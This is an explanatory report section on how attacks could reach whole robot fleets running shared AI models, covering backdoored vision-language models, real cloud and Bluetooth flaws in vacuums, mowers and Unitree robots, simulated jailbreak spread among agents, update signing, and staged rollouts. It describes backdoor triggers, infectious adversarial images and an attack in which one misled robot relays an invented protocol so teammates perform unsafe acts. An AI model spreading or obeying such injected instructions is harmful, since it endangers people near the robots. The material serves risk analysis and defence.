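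Other methods try to repair the model itself. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the layers that connect the vision encoder to the language model, which were unusually sensitive to small disturbances in backdoored models. The method finds the most sensitive groups of weights in these layers and resets them to the values they had before fine-tuning. It reduced attack success almost to zero in vision-language models that had learned a backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data.

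This repair works only if the original model is clean. If the attacker poisoned the base model before its release, as in INFUSE, resetting to the original values would restore the backdoor. When Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested a cruder repair, resetting up to 20 percent of the model's modules, INFUSE's score fell only from 95 to 90 percent.

Provenance records have a similar limit. A publisher's cryptographic signature lets a robot maker check that nobody has altered a model's files since they were signed, but a model poisoned before it was signed will still pass the check. Records of training data and parent models are more useful after someone discovers a backdoor, because they show which other models may have inherited it. Without them, each of the 50 companies in the earlier example would have to work out for itself whether its robots were affected.

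### Has anyone found one in use?

BadVLA, GoBA, State Backdoor and INFUSE tested only backdoors that the researchers had planted themselves, and none of the papers reports finding one in a robot at work. The papers demonstrated attacks and did not survey deployed models, so they provide little evidence of how common such backdoors are. A dormant backdoor would also leave few signs. If its trigger appeared, the operator might see only a robot that dropped a box or missed a shelf, and record an ordinary failure.

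## How could an attack reach many robots at once?

A phrase that defeats all 1,000 warehouse robots does no harm until the robots receive it. The same is true of a printed pattern or the trigger for a backdoor. There are four main ways for many robots to meet the same problem:

- A cloud service or app that can address every robot delivers the attacker's message or command.
- One compromised robot passes the attack to others.
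- Someone publishes a phrase or image, and many people try it on the robots near them.
- An ordinary event, such as a power cut, puts every robot in the same difficult situation without any attacker.

Researchers have used ordinary flaws in cloud services to reach thousands of real robots. Almost all the evidence that an attack on an AI model can spread from robot to robot comes from simulations.

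### A cloud service that can address every robot

A home robot usually stays connected to its maker's servers so that its owner can control it from a phone. When a command arrives, the server should check that the sender is a genuine user or device and has permission to control that robot. Several makers have got the permission check wrong.

In February 2026, engineer Sammy Azdoufal was writing an app to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. DJI's servers accepted his vacuum's identifying token for many other vacuums too, according to IAPP's *What an accidental hack of robot vacuums can teach us*. He could stream data, including live video, sound and floor plans, from roughly 7,000 vacuums in more than 20 countries. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* gives the number as 6,700 and reports that he could also control the vacuums.

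A flaw in Shark's vacuums exposed robots across a much wider area. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 took one apart and extracted the digital certificate that identified it to Amazon's cloud. Each vacuum should have had a private inbox there, but Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) explains that Shark's permissions let any vacuum's certificate write to the others' inboxes. This worked on vacuums in the same AWS Region, one of 39 separate areas into which Amazon divides its cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that the certificate allowed commands with root privileges, meaning full control of a vacuum's computer.

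In 24 hours, tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 devices responded to a probe (Rogerson, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, 2026). That is about 100 times the number of DJI vacuums. The 674,000 devices seemed reachable, but tokay0 tested the takeover only on two vacuums he had bought (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, 2026).

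The security researcher Andreas Makris found that every Yarbo robot mower had the same root password, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. If an owner changed it, the next update would restore the old one. SlashGear reports that Makris could control every active Yarbo mower in the world. The mowers weigh more than 200 pounds and have blades, so a takeover could cause serious injuries. When Makris told Yarbo, the company described the access as a deliberate design choice that helped it provide support.

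None of these researchers needed to fool an AI model, and a jailbreak adds little once an intruder controls a robot's computer. A jailbreak is more useful to an attacker who can only send the robots text. Suppose someone steals the login of a warehouse clerk, who can type tasks for all 1,000 robots but can't change their software or steer them directly. If the model reliably refuses dangerous tasks, the thief can waste a lot of the robots' time but can't easily make them hurt anyone. A phrase that gets past the refusals would make the stolen login much more dangerous.

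### How an infection grows or dies out

An attacker who can't get into the central service may need to reach only one robot, if the robots can pass the attack on through messages to each other. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng et al., 2024) simulated this kind of spread among software agents that chatted in random pairs. Most of the simulations used LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model that is now old. Each agent kept an album of recent images. In every round, half the agents each sent a partner a question and an image from their album, and the partner answered and saved the image.

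Gu and colleagues computed an image that an agent would choose from its album no matter what it planned to discuss. The image also made the agent ask a harmful question and made its partner give a harmful answer. The partner then had the image in its own album and could pass it on in a later round.

Let c be the share of agents that hold the image. When a holder asks the question, it has a chance β of passing the image to its partner. In each round, a holder also has a chance γ of losing the image, because the album has limited space and new images push out old ones. The chance that a random pair consists of a holder asking and a non-holder answering is c(1 − c), and there are half as many pairs as agents. The share of holders therefore changes at the rate

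dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term represents agents that gain the image, and the second those that lose it. If β is no more than 2γ, the image dies out. Otherwise, the share of agents that have it settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

Suppose the warehouse robots exchange images in this way, with β at 0.4, and an image stays in a robot's memory for ten rounds on average, so γ is 0.1. A robot with the image asks the question in half of the rounds and succeeds in 40 percent of those. While the image is rare, each robot that holds it therefore infects about 0.2 others per round, or about two over ten rounds. The image spreads until about 500 of the 1,000 robots hold it.

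If the operator clears the robots' memories more often, so that an image lasts four rounds on average (γ = 0.25), each infected robot infects at most 0.8 others before it loses the image. Even if 100 robots start with the image, the expected number of infected robots falls by at least 5 percent per round and drops below ten within 45 rounds. The expected number can grow only if robots keep an image for more than five rounds on average.

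In the simulations, shortening the agents' memory slowed the spread but did not stop it. In tests with 256 agents and albums of ten images, 78 to 90 percent of agents were producing harmful output in the sixteenth round. With albums of two images, the figure was 44 to 56 percent, but the infection still reached 90 percent of agents about seven rounds later.

Above the dividing line, a larger population gives little protection because early growth is exponential. If every transfer succeeded and no agent lost the image, infecting a billion agents would take about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. In the million-agent simulation, almost all the agents produced harmful output before the 32nd round. Gu and colleagues started that simulation with the image in 1,024 albums to save computation. According to their equation, starting with one album would have added about 14 rounds.

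Mixing models didn't stop the spread either. Gu and colleagues ran half the agents on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, then computed an image that worked on both and infected nearly all the agents. An attacker who didn't know about the second model would probably have done worse.

### One misled robot in a team

Written prompts infected no agents in Gu and colleagues' simulations. Two years later, *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that text alone could spread unsafe behaviour through simulated robot teams. Each robot had a language-model planner, and the robots coordinated by exchanging messages. The attacker could talk to only one robot and had no access to its software or the model's weights.

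The attacker first gains the entry robot's cooperation over several messages and gets it to accept an invented coordination protocol. The robot then relays the protocol to its teammates, and each one that accepts it can relay it further. Once the protocol has spread, the attacker requests unsafe actions, and the robots relay these requests in the same way.

Huang and colleagues tested three scenarios. In a warehouse, the attacker tried to make patrol robots leave their assigned zones. In a hospital, the attacker tried to make robots use their cameras where privacy rules forbade it. In the third scenario, robots escorted a carrier with a bomb, and the attacker tried to gain control of the carrier in a crowded area. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 each controlled the robots in all three scenarios, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 controlled them only in the warehouse.

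On average, the attack took between 3 and 12.2 rounds to compromise the whole team. Across all the tests, the robots committed 832 unsafe acts, of which the entry robot directly triggered 38.5 percent and messages forwarded by other robots triggered 61.5 percent. About 10 percent followed a chain of at least five messages, so the attack didn't depend on the entry robot contacting each teammate directly.

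A model that refused harmful requests from outside could still spread them within the team. GPT-5.1 scored perfectly on a separate test of resistance to malicious instructions, but the attack compromised its warehouse team in 4.4 rounds, compared with 11.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This may be because a request from a teammate looks like normal coordination. A more capable model may also follow the team's communication rules more reliably, including rules an attacker invented.

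Some of the study's scores sound more alarming than they are. "Infectiousness", which ranged from 0.52 to 0.90, is a weighted score that gives more credit when an attack travels through several robots, not the share of robots infected. "Obedience" reached 1.00, but it counts only the instructions that the entry robot had accepted. "Stealthiness" is the share of all messages that came from the robots rather than the attacker, so it doesn't measure whether a supervisor would notice the attack.

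Huang and colleagues don't state how many robots were in each team, so these results may not carry over to a fleet of 1,000. Robots in a large warehouse may also not need to communicate with one another if a central scheduler assigns their tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest studying an alternative in which a separate language model plans centrally for the team. That could remove the messages between robots, but an attacker who misled the central planner could reach the whole team directly.

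### Spread by radio

An attack may also pass between robots through ordinary software flaws, without either robot's model reading a message. In September 2025, Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack on the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on Unitree's robots. According to Hackaday's *Unitree humanoid robot exploit looks like a bad one* (2025), every affected robot had the same built-in encryption keys, and the secret word for starting a connection was "unitree". Once connected, an attacker could hide a command in the Wi-Fi settings that the robot would run with full privileges.

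UniPwn worked on two kinds of robot dog and two kinds of humanoid. Despite their different bodies, all Unitree models use firmware derived from one codebase, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws. A compromised robot could scan for others in Bluetooth range and "automatically compromise them", the researchers claimed in IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. But the US cybersecurity agency CISA classed the attack as not automatable in an assessment that GCVE reproduces.

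UniBLEed, Olivier Laflamme's 2026 attack on Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid, combined Bluetooth with a cloud flaw. Each robot had its own key, but Unitree's cloud service would give that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme tested the spread on two robots in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, the month before he published, and he said this broke the attack as demonstrated.

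The equation from *Agent Smith* suggests why such an attack might be hard to stop once started. An image eventually drops out of an agent's album, but an intruder with full control of a robot's computer may stay until someone reinstalls the software, so the recovery rate γ could be close to zero. Distance is the main limit, because robots that work side by side could infect each other quickly, whereas a robot alone in a house might never come within range of another.

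### A phrase that anyone can try

A jailbreak can also reach many robots if someone posts it online and other people repeat it. Each person usually affects only the robots nearby, and different people will try it at different times. Suppose a maker has sold 50,000 home robots, one owner in 1,000 tries the jailbreak in the first week, and it works 30 percent of the time. Then 15 robots would be compromised over the week. If an attacker could send the same jailbreak to every robot through the maker's app, about 15,000 would comply at once.

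The maker may notice the first few incidents and block the phrase before many people have tried it. A recording could spread the phrase faster. If it were in the soundtrack of a popular video, it might reach robots in thousands of living rooms without their owners intending an attack. In the BT6 team's demonstration, speech near a Unitree robot dog influenced its Google planner, which suggests that some robots would respond to a phrase played aloud.

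Published jailbreaks may work better than standardised prompts written by researchers. Huang and colleagues tried several kinds of malicious prompt on single robots before testing the spread between robots. The models mostly handled the standardised prompts well, but failed more clearly on a set of "in-the-wild" jailbreaks. In some of these failures, the model produced output that the robot couldn't turn into a valid action, which might stop the robot but wouldn't let an attacker direct it.

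One person can expose many robots to a printed attack by hanging it where they all have to pass. A sign beside the warehouse's only charging area might come into view of all 1,000 robots within a day. The attacker would have to visit only once, though whether the sign worked on each robot would depend on the model and the camera angle.

Attacks on ordinary software can become public before the maker has a fix, sometimes by accident. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes giving Unitree a confidential report on flaws in its Go2 robot dog. In November 2025, a researcher at another laboratory unknowingly shared the report on X and deleted the post after Laflamme's team contacted him. Unitree released an over-the-air patch for one of the flaws on 24 February 2026, more than three months later. Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn deliberately, after months of trying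 to report it. The flaws were still unpatched on the day of disclosure, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* (2025).

### The San Francisco power cut

Robots can stall together without any attack. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). The power cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at its peak.

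Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation before crossing, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. Waymo paused its service and instructed the cars to pull over. It had resumed normal service by Sunday evening, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

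A backlog can grow quickly even if the extra demand is modest. Suppose a fleet's remote staff can answer ten requests a minute, and the cars normally send six. If an outage raises the rate to 15, the queue grows by five requests a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait ten minutes for an answer. This can happen even if each car behaves sensibly, because they all rely on the same staff.

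According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first, which may be difficult if the operator treats every car as independent. The stall began with a common cause and may then have grown through a cascade.

Waymo has not published how many cars stalled, so outsiders can't calculate what share of the fleet failed. Waymo's account doesn't attribute the stalls to an error in the driving model. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it operated on a smaller scale, and it said afterwards that it was changing them to suit its current size. An attacker who could make many cars request help at once might be able to cause a similar stall without hacking any of them.

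### What do the cases prove?

The table compares the security flaws, but its numbers measure different things. Azdoufal had access to thousands of vacuums, tokay0 counted devices that responded to a probe, and Laflamme tested whether an attack could spread between two robots.

| Case | Shared part | Number of robots | Control gained | Repair | Role of an AI model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
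| DJI Romo vacuums | Servers that accepted one vacuum's token for others | 6,700 to 7,000 | Video, sound, floor plans and remote control | DJI released updates, though some concerns remained at the time | None reported | SlashGear, IAPP |
| Yarbo mowers | One root password | Every active mower, total not given | Full control | Yarbo repaired some app flaws but had not yet patched the mowers' own software | None reported | SlashGear |
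| Unitree, UniPwn | Built-in keys and common firmware | Four model lines, total not given | Full control from Bluetooth range | None when the researchers disclosed it | None reported | Hackaday, IEEE RAS, BeyondMachines |
| Unitree, UniBLEed | Cloud service that gave out other robots' keys | Two in the test of spread | Full control of the computer that runs movement | Cloud fix in July 2026; new firmware in September reportedly blocks the attack | A file-handling bug in the chat software, not a jailbreak | The Hacker News, Modern Robotics & A.I. |
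| Shark vacuums | Cloud permissions that were too broad | About 674,000 responded; tokay0 tested two | Full control, including live video on some models | Cloud fix on 20 July 2026 | None reported | Rogerson, Tom's Hardware, Modern Robotics & A.I. |

These cases show that one person can gain access to thousands of robots. The shared weakness in each case was a key, a password, a server or conventional software, so they don't show that one jailbreak can defeat a whole fleet. One of the two flaws in UniBLEed was in the robot's AI chat module, according to Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”*, but it concerned how the module stored uploaded files, and the attacker didn't have to manipulate the model.

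The lack of a fleet-wide jailbreak is weak evidence that one couldn't happen, because few large fleets run a shared foundation model and an attacker who finds a master password doesn't need a jailbreak. Security flaws of this kind are common. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON security conference, published a database of known weaknesses. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 167 of its 255 robot-specific entries describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without logging in or waiting for a user to act. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255. These figures don't measure how many robots have the flaws.

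Most of the people in these cases were researchers who reported what they found, but one hacker used Ecovacs vacuums to shout obscenities and racial slurs, according to Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026). Recorded Future considers it almost certain that a major incident involving AI-driven robots will occur within a decade. The company sells security monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in that forecast.

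The same report describes the closest real-world case to a jailbreak that spreads. At GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, researchers hijacked robots with voice commands and short-range wireless attacks, and the attacks spread to nearby robots, including some that weren't in use. Recorded Future doesn't separate the effects of the two methods, so the voice command may have hijacked only the first robot, and the attack may have spread to the others through a wireless flaw.

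## Do over-the-air updates fix a fleet or endanger it?

Unitree could close the cloud flaw behind UniBLEed on its own servers, but a flaw in a robot's own software or model stays until the robot gets new software or model weights. Makers can send these as an over-the-air update, which robots download through a network. A single update can repair a whole fleet within days, but a faulty or malicious update can reach every robot the same way.

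### From the build server to the robot

Suppose the maker of the 1,000 warehouse robots wants to correct the way they dock at their chargers. The update goes through nine steps:

1. Build: engineers turn their code, or newly trained weights, into a file that the robots can install.
2. Test: they try the file in simulation and on a few robots of their own.
3. Sign: a signing system computes a hash of the file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs it with a secret key.
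4. Publish: the maker puts the file and its signature on a server.
5. Download: each robot reports its current version and fetches the new one.
6. Verify: the robot recomputes the hash and checks the signature with a public key that the maker installed at the factory.
7. Install: the robot stores the new version, ideally beside the old one, and restarts.
8. Report: it sends back its version number and any errors.
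9. Roll back: if the new version fails, the robot or the maker restores the old one.

A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The file can still be unsafe, because the signing system will also sign a file that contains a coding error or a backdoored model.

A signature also does not prove that a file is current. An attacker who controls a robot's network connection could keep offering it outdated software with a genuine signature, so that a known flaw stays open. A robot can prevent this by refusing any version older than its own. That rule also interferes with step 9, so a maker that wants to restore old software may have to release it again under a new version number.

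### Why one stolen key should not be enough

If a maker signs everything with one key, a thief who gets that key can write software for the whole fleet. The Update Framework, an open design for update systems, aims to limit this damage by using several keys. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes four roles, each of which signs a different list:

- Root lists the keys that robots should trust for each role, and how many of them have to sign.
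- Targets lists the update files, with their hashes and sizes.
- Snapshot lists the current version of every targets list, so that an attacker can't combine old lists with new ones.
- Timestamp identifies the latest snapshot and expires quickly, so a robot that stops receiving fresh timestamps can tell that someone may be withholding updates.

Uptane adapts this design to cars, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. It uses two repositories. Human administrators sign all approved software in the Image repository with offline keys. The Director repository is an automated server that chooses which software each car should install and signs those choices with online keys. Computers in the car that do full verification check both repositories, so an intruder who takes over the Director can't make them install unapproved software, but could still select a harmful combination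 of approved files. Some of a car's computers are too weak to check more than the Director's signature, so an attacker with the Director's key and access to the car's internal network could install malicious software on them.

Uptane suggests requiring signatures from at least five of eight administrators for root, the most powerful role. Suppose a thief has a 5 percent chance of getting any one administrator's key in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of getting five or more is about 1 in 65,000. But independence is as doubtful for key thefts as for robot failures. If all eight administrators keep their keys on one server, a single break-in exposes them all, so Uptane recommends storing each key separately. According to Uptane, there is no benefit in requiring several of the Director's online keys, because an intruder on the server could use all of them.

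Recovery from a key theft can be slow even with this design. The root role can replace stolen keys over the air on computers that do full verification. Uptane still recommends a manual update, perhaps at a dealership, because someone should inspect the car and a compromised computer is hard to repair securely from a distance. For a robot fleet, this would mean sending a technician to every machine.

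### One repair for the whole fleet

The best argument for a uniform fleet is that one repair can reach every connected robot. If the 1,000 warehouse robots ran 50 different models, the maker might have to write and test 50 repairs.

Waymo's robotaxis show how fast a central repair can be. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the cars might slow down for deep water on faster roads but not stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that the regulator estimated that all 3,791 recalled cars had the defect. Waymo owned every car, so it didn't have to wait for anyone else to act. By the end of 20 April, all of them had an interim update that tightened their weather limits and changed their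 maps.

The interim update limited where and when the cars drove. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy for handling deep water when the regulator, NHTSA, wrote to the company on 11 May (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

Another Waymo recall followed the same pattern. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May while it worked on a fix, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that Waymo began sending out new software on 16 June and had it on all cars capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Distribution took 13 of the 79 days between the first incident and the completed repair.

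Sometimes a central repair is complete before the public hears of the recall. In some situations, Waymo's cars stopped for a school bus but drove on while its red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that Waymo updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before filing the report.

### Repairs that wait for the owner

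Many robot makers don't control the machines they have sold. In May 2026, Universal Robots, a Danish company whose robot arms work beside people, disclosed a serious flaw, CVE-2026-8153, in the arms' operating system, PolyScope 5. The flaw was in conventional software, not a learned model. It let anyone who could reach a network service called the Dashboard Server run commands on the robot without logging in. CISA judged that attackers could automate the attack, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026).

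Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) tells customers to install version 5.25.1 from the company's support site. As TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* points out, the fix does nothing until someone installs it. A factory may delay installation if it would have to stop a production line. If owners installed the fix on half of the remaining unpatched robots each month, 1,250 of 10,000 robots would still have the flaw after three months.

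Universal Robots advised owners who couldn't update at once to put the robots behind a firewall, turn off the Dashboard Server if they didn't need it, or let only trusted computers connect. An attacker had to get into the factory's network first, because the robots are not normally reachable from the internet. Vera Mens, who found the flaw, doubted that this would be difficult. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, she said that factory networks often lack internal barriers and that an attack could spread from one arm to a whole fleet. When Universal Robots published its advice, CISA had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw.

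Automatic updates avoid this delay, but they take a decision away from the owner. Yarbo's updates, for example, restored the shared root password on mowers whose owners had changed it.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to repair than a coding error

Once engineers find a coding error, they can often correct a few lines and add a test that fails if the error returns. They can't do the same for the phrase that jailbreaks the warehouse robots, because the model's weights contain no faulty line to correct. They can train the model further on examples of refusing the phrase, but it may still accept a translation, a misspelling or the same request written as a film script.

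Suppose the new training blocks 99 percent of possible rewordings. An attacker who tries 100 of them, each with an independent 1 percent chance of success, still has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works. Programs such as RoboPAIR automate this search, so 100 attempts may take little effort.

Further training can also change behaviour unrelated to the jailbreak, because the same weights handle every task. A model that has learned to refuse requests to ram doors might also stop pushing open the swing doors on its normal route. The maker therefore has to repeat its safety tests. Detecting a small drop in the success rate takes thousands of trials, as it does with a backdoored model. At five minutes each, 6,000 trials would occupy 100 robots for five hours. They would cover only ordinary work and wouldn't show whether the updated model had new weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

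A filter, a separate program that checks instructions before they reach the model or commands before they reach the motors, is much quicker to change than the model's weights. If all 1,000 robots get their instructions from one scheduling service, an engineer could block a phrase that triggers failures there within hours. But rewording an instruction can easily evade a filter that looks for certain words, and a broader filter may block legitimate work. If the fleet receives a million instructions a day and the filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000, staff must sort out 1,000 blocked tasks daily. A text filter also can't stop a printed pattern from disturbing a robot's vision.

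Another quick measure is to switch off the feature that the attack uses. The warehouse could disable spoken instructions until the maker has a new model, much as Waymo kept its cars off freeways. This makes the fleet less useful, but it blocks every rewording of a spoken phrase.

How a repair reaches the robots depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a planner in the cloud can replace the weights on its own servers, with no download to the robots. Operators may then find that their robots behave differently, as they may after a change to the system prompt. If the model runs on the robots, each one has to download the new version. A model with three billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is a 6-gigabyte file.

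A repair to a base model doesn't automatically reach the models that other companies have derived from it. Each company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the repaired version, test the result and send it to its own robots. If a company has gone out of business, its customers may keep the old model for years.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

An update can also cause a mass failure. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon security software, and the computers crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. Desmarais's *It's been a year since the Crowdstrike global outage* (2025) reports that hospitals, airlines, banks and government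 offices lost systems.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule that the company added in February 2024. The new type had 21 fields, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the program never needed a value for it. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value there. The program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

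Several checks had missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program that checked each new rule was written on the assumption that customers' computers would supply 21 values, so it approved the faulty rule.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but that didn't fix the machines that had already crashed. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so a computer could crash again before it fetched the corrected file. heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* (2025) reports that many computers needed repair by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99 percent of Falcon's Windows installations to be back online. If 10,000 robots failed this way and each needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, ten technicians would need more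 than six working weeks to repair them.

CrowdStrike already had a safeguard against bad updates, but only for its main software. Its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* describes a staged rollout of new versions, first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty rule went through a separate, faster channel that let CrowdStrike respond to new attacks without changing the program's code. A robot maker that rushed out a filter against a new jailbreak would be sending a similarly small, urgent file, and might also be tempted to skip the staged rollout.

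Within six days, CrowdStrike had fixed the coding error by adding a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. It also began sending rules out in stages. CrowdStrike's own account of its improvements, *One Year Later* (2025), adds that the software can now detect repeated crashes and start the computer in a safe mode, and that customers can delay rules or lock their computers to a particular version. IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike's outage impact IT teams* (2025) reports that Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, has seen many customers prioritize staggered rollouts and testing before deployment.

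According to OODA Loop's *Ongoing Lessons from the 2024 CrowdStrike Outage*, Microsoft previewed a design in 2025 that runs security tools outside the kernel, the core of Windows, so that a broken tool does less damage. A robot maker could apply the same idea by keeping the update program separate from the model, so that a robot with a broken model could still download a repair.

### When an attacker writes the update

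Attackers have a reason to target updates, because robots install any update that passes their checks. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in a public list of software flaws, describes a weakness in how Unitree protected its firmware, the robots' built-in software. Unitree encrypted its updates, but an attacker could obtain the key material and alter an update, and the robot would still accept it. Andreas Makris, who also found the Yarbo password, discovered the flaw. It appeared to affect every product that Unitree offered on 26 February 2026.

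A public-key signature avoids this weakness. The robot holds only the public key, which is used to check updates, so a person who takes the robot apart still can't sign one.

The flaw lets an attacker forge an update, but the attacker still has to get it onto a robot. When the CVE Program published the entry, nobody had publicly documented a way to do that without the owner's knowledge. The entry also rates the attack as local and requiring user action, and CISA classed it as not automatable. VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical* claims that attackers could silently deliver altered firmware through the manufacturer's update channel, but the CVE entry doesn't support that claim, and VicOne sells security products. To reach a whole fleet this way, an attacker would probably also need control of Unitree's update servers or of the robots' connections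 to them.

VicOne also describes a hypothetical attack on 50 warehouse robots. An intruder breaks into the maker's signing system and adds a backdoored model to the monthly update, with a yellow floor marker as the trigger. The robots pass their tests and work normally until one sees a yellow marker on a night shift. The signature is genuine, so verification on the robot doesn't catch the backdoor. VicOne recommends comparing a model's weights with a trusted hash before each update. That would expose a model swapped in after the maker recorded the hash, but not one poisoned before then.

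### A staged rollout to 10,000 robots

Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in service. It sends each update to 1 percent of them, waits a week and then sends it to the rest if nothing has gone wrong. If an update makes robots crash when they restart, 100 robots fail and the other 9,900 keep the old version.

Rarer faults are easier to miss. If each updated robot has a chance q of showing the fault on any day, the chance that n robots show it at least once in T days is

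1 − (1 − q)^(nT)

With 100 robots, seven days and a q of 1 in 1,000, the maker has about a 50 percent chance of missing the fault and sending it to the whole fleet, where it would strike about ten robots a day. To be 95 percent sure of seeing the fault beforehand, the maker would have to run the first stage for 30 days or put about 430 robots in it.

Even if the fault appears, the maker may not recognise it. Suppose one robot in 50 already fails on a normal day. The first 100 robots would have about 14 ordinary failures in the week, and often as few as 10 or as many as 18, so an extra failure would go unnoticed unless it looked unusual. The first robots also need to work in the same variety of conditions as the rest. A trial limited to a dry city would probably not have revealed that Waymo's cars could drive into floodwater.

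If the update contains a backdoor, the first stage won't reveal it while the trigger is absent. The 100 robots work normally, the maker sees no reason to stop, and all 10,000 receive the update. Waiting longer doesn't help if the attacker alone decides when the trigger appears. The table compares different faults under the same plan.

| Fault in the update | Chance that the first 100 robots show it within a week | Robots that receive the update |
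|---|---|---|
| Crash on restart | Practically 100% | 100 |
| Failure on 1 in 1,000 robot-days | 50% | 100 if the maker notices it, otherwise 10,000 |
| Backdoor with a trigger that a robot meets by chance once in a million days | 0.07% | Almost always 10,000 |
| Backdoor with a trigger that only the attacker can present | 0% | 10,000 |

CrowdStrike's error resembled both the top and the bottom of this table at different times. The rule of 19 July crashed computers almost at once, so sending it to 1 percent of them first would probably have limited the damage to about 85,000 machines. But the mismatch between 21 fields and 20 values had been on customers' computers since February. No staged rollout in those months would have revealed it, because no rule had yet used the last field.

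Waiting also leaves robots exposed when the update is a repair. Suppose people are already using a jailbreak that compromises one unrepaired robot in 500 each day. During a week's wait, it would compromise about 139 of the 9,900 robots without the repair. If one update in 500 is bad enough to disable every robot that installs it, sending the repair to all 10,000 at once would disable 20 robots on average, far fewer than 139. But that average comes from one update in 500 disabling the whole fleet, and a maker that sent an update to everyone every week could expect that to happen about once in ten years.

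The maker could use a first stage much shorter than a week. An update that crashes robots on restart does so within minutes, so even one hour would be enough to catch it. At this rate of attack, the maker would lose about one robot to attackers during the delay.

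## What limits the damage when the shared model fails?

A staged rollout limits how many robots receive a faulty update, but it doesn't protect against a weakness in the model that every robot already runs. An operator can prepare for such a weakness by running different models on different robots, so that one attack affects only part of the fleet. The operator can also add safeguards that block harmful commands from any model.

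### Splitting a fleet among four models

Suppose the warehouse operator can run all 1,000 robots on one model or divide them equally among four. An attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking each model this year and disabling every robot that runs it. With one model, the operator has a 10 percent chance of losing the whole fleet. With four models that fail independently, that chance falls to 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent, because the attacker would have to break all four.

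Partial losses become more common, though. The chance that none of the four models fails during the year is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, so the chance of losing at least a quarter of the fleet rises from 10 to 34 percent. The expected loss remains 100 robots.

If the warehouse can fill its orders with 750 robots, the operator should prefer four models. If the main danger is that a single hijacked robot injures someone, one model is safer, because with four models an attacker has four chances to find a weak one.

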